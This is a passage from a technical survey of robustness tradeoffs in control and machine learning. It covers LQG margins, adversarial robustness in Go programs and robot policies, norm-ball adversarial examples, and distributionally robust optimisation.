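The standard solution is a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, compares the predicted and actual measurements, and corrects its state estimate by the difference times a gain. The designer chooses the gain that minimises the estimate's mean squared error for the expected noise. Using this estimate in an LQR gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which achieves the lowest possible average value of the LQR's objective for a plant with Gaussian noise.

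For a while, nobody knew whether the LQG controller kept any of the LQR's margins. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in a three-word abstract: "There are none." His proof is a plant with two states, of which the sensor measures only the first:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The noise $w$ disturbs the plant with intensity $\sigma$, and the noise $v$ disturbs the measurement $y$ with intensity 1. The cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller sets $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$, where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by $d(y - \hat x_1)$. The two gains are

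$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

If the actuator has $m$ times its modelled strength, the loop can be stable only when

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

Both limits approach 1 as $q$ and $\sigma$ grow. When $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 60, $f$ and $d$ are 10, and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 1% too strong. When $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 9,600, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is only 0.01% too strong. If sensors measured both states, the same regulator would be stable for every $m$ above $2/f$, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

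The guarantee disappears when the controller uses an estimate instead of the measured state. The filter predicts the effect of each command as if $m$ were exactly 1. When $m$ is different, the estimate is wrong by an amount that depends on the controller's commands, and the controller then bases its next command on that estimate. Raising $q$ or $\sigma$ makes this worse, even though, as Doyle remarks, engineers had often adjusted these settings to try to make a loop less sensitive. This result leads Recht, in *At least it's an ethos?*, to call the LQR's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion".

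A robust controller is possible for this plant, because the problem doesn't come from a limit that constrains every controller, such as Bode's integral. To improve robustness, Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise, which makes it somewhat less accurate. The table shows the results for his plant with $q = \sigma = 1$. The modified filters are designed as if the plant's noise entered only through the actuator and were much stronger than it is. The costs are for a correctly modelled actuator.

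| Source of the state | Actuator strengths tolerated ($m$) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal filter | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| Filter designed for noise of intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Filter designed for noise of intensity 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.0 | about 600 |
| Exact measurement of both states | 0.47 upwards | 0.05 |

The modified filter can recover nearly all of the lower margin, but at an extremely high average cost. Adding a second sensor would give a wider range than any of the filters and cut the cost to a twentieth. Other designs might achieve similar margins at a lower cost, and most plants are less difficult than this one, which Doyle chose to make a point. He concluded that designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller individually.

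### What protection costs in average performance

How much average performance a controller gives up for protection depends on the plant. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, adapted the idea of adversarial training to calculate this loss. At each time step $t$, the plant receives both a random disturbance $w_t$ and a deliberately harmful one $\delta_t$:

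$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t .$$

The adversary knows everything that has happened so far but can't foresee later noise. Its disturbances may have an average squared size of at most $\varepsilon$. The designer minimises

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac1T\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2 \le T\varepsilon}\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\big)\Big],$$

in which the maximum is inside the average, as in adversarial training. With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary average cost. With no random noise it becomes $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ control, the standard worst-case method, whose controllers are often conservative.

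For their bounds, Lee and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a price of $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared disturbance, so a large $\gamma$ means a weak adversary. They assumed that the controller measures the whole state, and compared the robust controller with the LQR when no adversary is present. Once $\gamma$ is large enough, the extra average cost satisfies

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4} \;\le\; \text{extra cost} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu},$$

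where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the random noise and $c_1$ and $c_2$ contain other properties of the plant. The number $\nu$ measures controllability, and is small if the input can barely move some part of the state. The number $\eta$ is large if disturbances build up easily in the loop with the ordinary LQR. Protection is therefore cheap when the input can move every part of the state easily, and expensive when disturbances have a strong hold on the plant.

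A plant with one state, $x_{t+1} = x_t + bu_t + w_t + \delta_t$, gives a rough idea of the size of the tradeoff. Here $w_t$ is noise with variance 1, $\delta_t$ is the disturbance, and the cost is $x^2 + u^2$. Reducing the harm from the worst disturbance by 27% raises the average cost from 1.62 to 1.69 (4.5%) with a strong actuator ($b = 1$), and from 10.5 to 11.3 (7.1%) with a weak one ($b = 0.1$). The absolute increase is about ten times as large with the weak actuator.

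The bounds identify the plants in which protection is likely to reduce average performance substantially, but they are too loose to predict by how much. The upper bound contains high powers of several quantities, and the two bounds depend on different properties of the plant. Lee and colleagues also proved bounds for predicting the state from noisy measurements, where observability (how well the measurements reveal each part of the state) replaces controllability. For controllers that have to estimate the state and act on it, they report only simulations, in which poor controllability and poor observability made each other's effects worse.

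### Cameras and changed sensor noise

A self-driving vehicle may get its position from a neural network that interprets camera images. The network's errors act as measurement noise, and engineers estimate their size from the training data. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) examines what happens when the noise changes, for instance because of rain.

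The problem already appears with a single reading. Suppose the true position has mean 0 and variance 1, the camera's error has variance $r$, and the estimate is $k$ times the reading. The expected squared error is

$$(1-k)^2 + k^2 r .$$

If $r$ is 0.1 in clear weather, the best $k$ is 0.91 and the error is 0.09. If rain raises $r$ to 2.5, the error with the same $k$ rises to 2.07, about twice what it would be if the vehicle ignored the camera. With $k = 0.5$, the error is 0.28 in clear weather and 0.88 in rain. The error grows by $k^2$ for each unit of added noise, so an estimate that relies more on the camera is more sensitive to changes in its noise.

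Al Makdah and colleagues proved the same for linear filters that track a moving state with a fixed correction gain. The frontier runs from a filter that ignores the sensor to the Kalman filter, which is both the most accurate and the most sensitive. Any increase in accuracy along this frontier makes the filter more sensitive.

They then simulated a vehicle that follows a set path. With the expected noise, the vehicle stayed closer to the path when its controller used a Kalman filter than when it used a robust filter. When the noise variance rose from 0.1 to 2.5, the robust filter did better. The pattern also held when they tested six filters with camera errors from a driving simulator, which don't follow a bell curve. They have numerical results for the complete control loop but no proof.

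Their paper presents the result as a fundamental limitation of data-driven algorithms, a much broader claim than the theorem supports. The theorem assumes a fixed gain, so it would not apply to a filter that recognised rain and relied less on the camera. *Learning Robust Models for Control*, a thesis from the University of California, Riverside, limits sensitivity during training instead. Its method learns a controller from expert demonstrations while keeping the controller's Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, below a set value.

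### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The best Go programs play far better than any human, but specially trained opponents can beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet they lose to human amateurs. They win by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly, and human experts have learned to do the same.

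In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was extra training on positions from known attacks, which KataGo's developer had already added. The second was nine rounds of training in which an opponent learned to attack and the program learned to defend. The third replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design, a vision transformer. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

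| Program | Positions searched per move | Games won by the trained opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97 |
| No defence | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After training on known attacks, KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But training that opponent further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, raised the opponent's win rate from 0% to 92%. The nine-round defence gave partial protection against a new opponent, which won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move and 4% when it searched 4,096.

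Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no fundamental tradeoff between average strength and robustness, because one player's win is always the other's loss. A perfect player would have no weakness for an opponent to exploit. On this view, the losses come from a robustness gap left by training, most likely because in self-play a program practises only against copies of itself and may never meet the odd strategies that defeat it. Closing the gap may still require a tradeoff in practice. In the nine-round defence, the program played 18% of its training games against an adversary, and the team accepted that this might reduce its ordinary strength.

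### Learned robot policies

Vision-language-action models control a robot directly from camera images and a written instruction. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best open models succeed 93% to 98% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied the camera, lighting, background, layout, instruction, sensor noise and starting position. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the robot's hardware and setup in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. Across eight models, average success fell from 93.2% with no change to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

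Some of these changes resemble the errors in the theory of margins. When Cui and colleagues made the robot's movements 5% to 50% too strong or too weak, most models lost only 4 to 7 points of success on average. A likely reason is that the models receive the arm's actual position before computing the next movement, so errors don't accumulate. Reducing the control rate from 20 to 5 commands per second was far more harmful and cut success to 15.3%. At the normal rate, the arm completes about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to command larger movements than they need. At the lower rate, the arm completes 64%, so each command has nearly four times its usual effect and the arm overshoots.

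Here too, robustness depends on where the state estimate comes from. Adding noise to the arm position reported to the models had no measurable effect, apparently because they locate the arm from camera images. Adding the same noise to the position that the low-level controller uses to move the arm reduced one model's success rate from 96% to 47% at an error of 2 centimetres. These results measure task completion in simulation at selected settings, so they don't establish a margin like the LQR's.

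Robust training improved performance only under the changes it included. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a model of the same design that received further training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. Each figure below the first row is an average over the five severity levels.

| Change to the robot's setup | OpenVLA-OFT: success (%) | OFT-Plus: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 97.0 |
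| Scene camera turned | 70.1 | 86.7 |
| Scene camera moved | 59.0 | 78.7 |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Movements in a rotated direction | 67.3 | 66.3 |
| Control rate changed | 66.1 | 65.3 |

OFT-Plus gained up to 20 points on camera changes without losing nominal performance, but success was already near 97%, so a small loss would have been hard to detect. Developers could add the remaining faults to training by randomly varying a simulator's settings.

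Nominal success is a poor guide to robustness among the best models. Five of the eight had nominal success between 96.6% and 97.6%, but their averages under the hardware changes ranged from 71.0% to 84.6%, and the model with the highest nominal success had the lowest average of the five. Similar reversals occurred in other tests. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), one model scored 95% under nominal conditions and another 94%, but under changed conditions the first scored 49.7% and the second 58.3%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best nominal score fell to 73.9%, while one with a lower nominal score kept 85.3%.

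These reversals are weak evidence of a tradeoff, because the models differ in design and training data and their nominal scores are close. The two models with the lowest nominal success in the LIBERO-RIG test were also the least robust. Results from small tests also vary a good deal by chance. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), which repeated 80 runs of household tasks under each changed condition, the strongest lighting change turned ten successes into failures and eight failures into successes. The strongest blur turned all 59 successes into failures, an effect too large to be chance.

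A change of method can remove much of the loss. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions lowered an existing model's success rate by 16 points, but lowered that of a model designed for varying cameras by only 0.8. Results on real robots vary more. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a robot to choose the same movement from different views of a scene. With cameras in new positions, the robot closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts but hung headphones on a stand in only 14 of 30. With ordinary training on several views, it hung the headphones in 5 of 30. That task requires precise alignment, and an unfamiliar viewpoint makes depth hard to judge.

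## Choosing which changes to an input to guard against

Adversarial training mainly protects a system against the kinds of change included in training, so developers have to choose those changes carefully. For image classifiers, the usual uncertainty set is a ball containing every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A ball is easy to compute with, but it leaves out many harmless changes and can include changes that alter the correct label.

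### Balls around an image

A norm measures the size of a change. If $\delta$ lists the change to every pixel value in an image, the two most common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance.

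Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 therefore lets every value move by up to 8 levels, so a mid-grey of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. The $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 that researchers often use for CIFAR-10 instead lets an adversary move one value by half its range, or move all 3,072 values in an image (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each) by about 2.3 levels each.

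Limiting changes to a ball around the original input makes both attacks and tests simple. An attack program can step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then pull back any value that has moved too far. Nobody has to inspect the altered images, because each one keeps the label of its original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that use such a ball. They add that the researchers who introduced this measure of robustness, including their co-author Ian Goodfellow, meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones.

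### Harmless changes outside the ball

Moving a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking almost the same to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms. Suppose a white vertical line, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moves one pixel to the right on a black background. Twenty pixels turn from white to black and twenty from black to white. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the $\ell_2$ distance is about 6.3.

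Attackers can also make obvious changes to parts of an image that don't matter. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which many researchers had failed to break with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An attack that altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A simpler attack, which drew a line at a random angle across the image, required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

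Enlarging the ball until it included such changes wouldn't help, because a ball that large would also contain images of other digits.

### Changes of label inside the ball

A classifier is too sensitive if a harmless change to an input alters its answer, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when a change alters the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training a classifier to give the same answer for all images within a set distance of the original can correct excessive sensitivity by making the classifier too invariant. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this problem, because it treats the original label as correct for every image within that distance.

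The smallest change that gives an image a new correct label has size $\varepsilon^*$. A ball with a radius smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ leaves out any larger changes that are harmless, while using a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*$ trains the classifier to ignore a change it should notice. For photographs, no radius avoids both problems. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, but random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

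A measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had it and one labelled example of each class could classify every image perfectly by giving it the class of the nearest example.

They then tested how often small changes to MNIST images make people see a different digit. For each of 100 test images, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and changed the test image towards it, within a fixed limit per pixel. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an altered image counted as a successful attack if at least 70% of its labels agreed on a new digit. With a limit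 of 0.3, 21% of the automated attacks and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

These images caused errors in a network with a mathematical guarantee. Another team had proved that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test images after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the uncertainty set is far too large, because it includes changes that change the label people would give. With a limit of 0.5, an adversary could turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

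This extreme radius may not fully explain the result. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with a radius below 0.1 also agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did, although this test used larger changes than their training did.

A classifier can become this invariant without losing test accuracy if the dataset contains an irrelevant clue that is hard to alter. Suppose that one feature is 0.5 or −0.5 and its sign determines the true class. A second feature is 1 or −1 and matches the class in 95% of the dataset, because the people who collected the data removed unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 95% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.99 per feature. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature alters the true class without altering the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit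 is an 8, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. The problem probably isn't limited to digits, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes within the usual radius had altered the class of some CIFAR-10 images. Some researchers have tried to defend against changes of up to 32/255 on that dataset, which are large enough to make an image resemble another class.

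### Conflicts between types of change

A classifier that withstands one harmless type of change may be worse at withstanding another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which have one strong feature and many weak ones. They considered two adversaries:

- The $\ell_\infty$ adversary, as in the original example, can change every feature slightly, which is enough to reverse all the weak ones.
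- The $\ell_1$ adversary can make changes that add up to at most 2 over all features, which is enough to turn the strong one from 1 to −1 or back.

Now take an input whose strong feature looks like the +1 class and whose weak features look like the −1 class. It could be a +1 example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a −1 example after the $\ell_1$ attack. The classifier has to give one answer, so it is right about one of these cases and wrong about the other. The same applies to inputs with the opposite mixture, and adding up all the cases gives

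$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty \text{ changes} \;+\; \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \text{ changes} \;\le\; 1.$$

A classifier that always answers "+1" gets 50% on both, and no classifier has a higher average. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts, because the rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

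The conflict was milder on real images. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ limit of 2000/255. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever type of change works on a given image.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under $\ell_\infty$ changes (%) | Under $\ell_1$ changes (%) | Under either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
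| Against $\ell_1$ changes | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Against the worse of the two | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The jointly trained network was four or five percentage points less accurate under each type of change than the network trained for that type alone. On MNIST the gap was much larger. Separate networks reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes, but the best joint network reached 52.4% when the attacker could choose among the three. Part of this gap came from the training method. Joint training made the slope of the network's loss function a poor guide for the search program used in training, so the network seemed robust until attacks that don't use the slope succeeded against it.

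Attackers can also combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could use either pixel changes or rotations and shifts, but not both. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix scaled-down versions of the two.

A later experiment on CIFAR-10, with more types of change, found a larger loss. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested networks against $\ell_\infty$ changes, $\ell_2$ changes, slight warping and recolouring. A network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes was 49.0% accurate under them, but 1.0% accurate when the attacker could pick any of the four types. Training against the worst of the four raised accuracy under the attacker's pick to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes to 25.7%. It also took about four times as long as training against $\ell_\infty$ changes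 alone, because the program had to run every attack on every image. Neither experiment shows how much of the loss a better training method could avoid.

### Distances fitted to human perception

A single measure of distance that matched human vision could replace this list of separate sets. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which feeds two images to a neural network and compares the network's internal activity:

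$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the rescaled outputs of the network's layers for image $x$. They trained classifiers against the worst change within a fixed distance of this kind.

In a test of LPIPS distance, people saw an original and an altered image for one second each and said whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This is good evidence that the measure ranks types of attack correctly, but weaker evidence about individual images.

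On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting network on five types of change not used in its training. It was 32.5% accurate when the attacker could choose among all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against $\ell_2$ changes and 0.5% for one trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% for the $\ell_2$ network and 81.7% for the $\ell_\infty$ network.

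The method's main weakness is that it can't yet protect a network against the set of changes it defines. The team's strongest attack within the perceptual limit cut the same network's accuracy to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage over joint training was modest. One version scored 21.9% against all four attacks, about the same as joint training, though it trained in a quarter of the time and without seeing any of the attacks. Another version scored 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for joint training.

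The approach is also circular, as Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out earlier. The best measures of similarity between images rely on neural networks, the very systems whose robustness researchers want to measure.

### Attack types withheld from training

Developers can't list every change an attacker might try, but they can test a system on types of change that they kept out of its training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test from six such types: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, artificial fog, artificial snow and a patterned noise. A program adjusts each change to do as much harm as possible. A score of 100 means a network is as accurate under that attack as networks trained against it.

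The table shows their results on ImageNet-100 for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. The radius is in levels out of 255.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on $\ell_\infty$ changes | Average score on the six withheld types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

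Training with a small radius tripled the average score on the withheld types. Beyond a radius of 8, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes kept rising for a while but robustness to the other types fell, so a researcher who measured only $\ell_\infty$ robustness would have chosen a network that was less robust to unforeseen attacks. Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave the best average score on the withheld types (50.7), with a clean accuracy of 76.8%.

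Doing well on a test of this kind doesn't guarantee robustness to other types of change, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their six types are not exhaustive. The test also loses its value if developers train on the published attacks, which Kang and colleagues ask them not to do.

### What attackers want and can do

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence meant for security should start from a real attacker. They sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve:

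- The content, as when someone illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to evade a copyright filter. Viewers will put up with obvious changes.
- An innocent appearance, as when a television advertisement contains a hidden command to a voice assistant.
- A payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email or the harmful function of a virus.
- Nothing at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

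They also looked for a case in which an attacker would need to make a change nobody could see, and found no convincing one. Researchers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

An attacker who can submit many ordinary inputs may not need to alter any of them, because they can wait for one that the system gets wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and argued in the same paper that the overall number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can easily find errors and use them again. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker is present. In one comparison he cited, a robust model was preferable to an ordinary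 one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this reasoning into a simple rule. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, that no attack fools the robust one, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model is then worth using only if the accuracy it loses, $z$, satisfies

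$$z < pA,$$

where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy and $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

Few robust image classifiers would pass this test. Those on the main CIFAR-10 track lost an average of 7.9 points of accuracy in Bunzel's closest comparison, so about one input in twelve would have to be an attack for them to pass. If the robust model gets only 53% of attacked images right, which was the average on that track, the share rises to about one in eight.

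The answer depends heavily on assuming that falling for an attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If it does a hundred times as much, the share drops to about one in 700. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ this much, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad and nobody can recover it. They still advise most companies against robust models, because attacks are unlikely or other safeguards stop them more cheaply. The 2023 preprint of the same paper recommends robust models only for attacks that someone could realistically carry out with a reasonable chance of success.

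Rules like this need an estimate of how often attacks will happen, and past experience can be a poor guide because attackers adapt. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat each new generation of ad blocker. A realistic set of changes is also hard to test. No program can reliably judge whether an altered video is still worth watching, so researchers must rely on human judgment or a rough substitute for it.

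### A test problem or a distraction

Researchers who defend the norm ball value it because it lets them measure progress. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a great deal since the work of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody could measure progress this way for "changes that preserve the content". Goodfellow regards work on small changes as basic research that may later help security. Raff and colleagues also see value in a laboratory version of the problem, but want separate benchmarks closer to real use.

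Gilmer and colleagues reply that the best solutions to the toy problem optimise the measure directly and don't seem to carry over to other attacks. They add that the measurements have often been wrong, because finding the worst change in a ball is a very hard computation. Later attacks showed that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues accept the study of small changes as a question about machine learning, but object to claims of better security made without naming a plausible attacker.

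The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that robustness inside the ball carries over to other changes only up to a point. Training with a small radius helped against all six withheld types on average, which supports using the ball as a test problem. Training with a large radius helped less, and the MNIST experiments show that it can also make a network ignore changes that matter. A classifier with higher robust accuracy at a larger radius may therefore be worse, and researchers can detect this only by testing it on changes outside the ball and checking the labels of changed inputs inside it.

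## Choosing which changes of population or environment to guard against

A chest X-ray classifier can work well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly at a new one because the patients, the equipment or the people labelling the images are different. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a standard way to train a model against such changes, minimises the worst-case risk over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of populations close to the training one. The result depends heavily on which populations the developer puts in $\mathcal{U}$.

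### Three kinds of set

A reweighting set lets the adversary make some cases more common and others rarer. A divergence limits how far the weights can move. If $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies of a case before and after the change, the set contains every population for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[f(q/p)\big] \le \rho,$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$ and $\rho$ is the radius of the set. Reweighting can represent an ageing patient population, as long as the training data include some old patients. It can't represent a new type of scanner. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, point out that if the developer builds the set around the observed examples, every population in it consists of those examples alone.

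A transport set avoids this problem by letting the adversary move cases to new values. The transport (or Wasserstein) distance between two populations is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the share of cases moved times how far they move. Moving every case by 0.1 takes an effort of 0.1, and so does moving a tenth of the cases by 1. Such a set can represent a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter, or a few badly miscalibrated scanners. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, a shift with transport distance $\varepsilon$ can raise the average loss by at most $K\varepsilon$, so this kind of DRO favours models whose loss changes slowly. Transport sets share a weakness with norm balls for single images, which is that a harmless change, such as photographing the same animal at night, can be very large when measured in pixel values.

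For the third kind of set, the developer sorts the training data into named groups, such as hospitals, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of them. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, and the worst-case risk is the loss on that group. This set can represent a change in the share of patients who come from each known hospital, but not a new hospital unlike any of them.

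Chen and Paschalidis also describe sets that contain every population with certain averages or variances. Critics have found these too conservative.

### The worst-off fifth

If the adversary can make any case up to five times as common, the worst-case loss is the average over the fifth of the population with the highest losses. Duchi (2020), in *Robustness and Optimization*, describes the general version, called conditional value at risk, as the loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole, with $\alpha$ equal to 20% in this case.

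Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on 10% of cases and 0 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.1. The worst-off 20% consists of all the cases with a loss of 1 and an equal number with a loss of 0, so its average loss is 0.5. A second model has a loss of 0.2 on every case. Choosing the second model over the first lowers the average loss over the worst-off 20% from 0.5 to 0.2 but raises the overall average from 0.1 to 0.2.

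The main advantage of reweighting sets is that the developer doesn't have to name the worst-off group or even know what its members have in common. This matters because a model may fail on a combination of age, illness and equipment that nobody thought to record.

### Why reweighting can return the ordinary classifier

The second model in this example is possible only if losses can take values between 0 and 1. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its loss is 0 or 1. If a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of cases, its error on the worst-off fifth is $5e$, or 100% once $e$ reaches 20%. Below that point, the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-fifth error, so DRO picks the same classifier as ordinary training.

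Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this for reweighting sets defined by a divergence. They also showed that the problem remains when training minimises a smooth loss, as it normally does, instead of counting errors. With unlimited data and no limit on the model's complexity, DRO with the usual smooth losses still leads to the Bayes classifier for the training population. With limited data and a simpler model, a solution to the DRO problem also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, which puts more weight on outliers and mislabelled examples.

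They blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately, and suggest letting it weight only whole groups. They tested all three methods with simple linear classifiers on eight datasets. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary error, then the error after the most harmful change in class frequencies. The radius allowed changes about as large as a group growing from 10% to just under 50% of the population.

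| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighting single examples (%) | Reweighting classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letters | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| Phishing websites | 6.1 / 7.6 | 6.4 / 8.2 | 6.0 / 6.5 |
| Satellite images | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

Reweighting individual examples raised the ordinary error on all eight datasets and lowered the worst-case error on only two. Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error on seven, but usually raised the ordinary error. The ordinary error did not rise for phishing websites. For satellite images, it rose by seven points with no improvement in the worst-case error.

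The negative result applies to classification. When a model predicts a quantity and the developer trains and tests it with the same loss, reweighting can make it more robust, although Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can then dominate training.

### Training for the worst group

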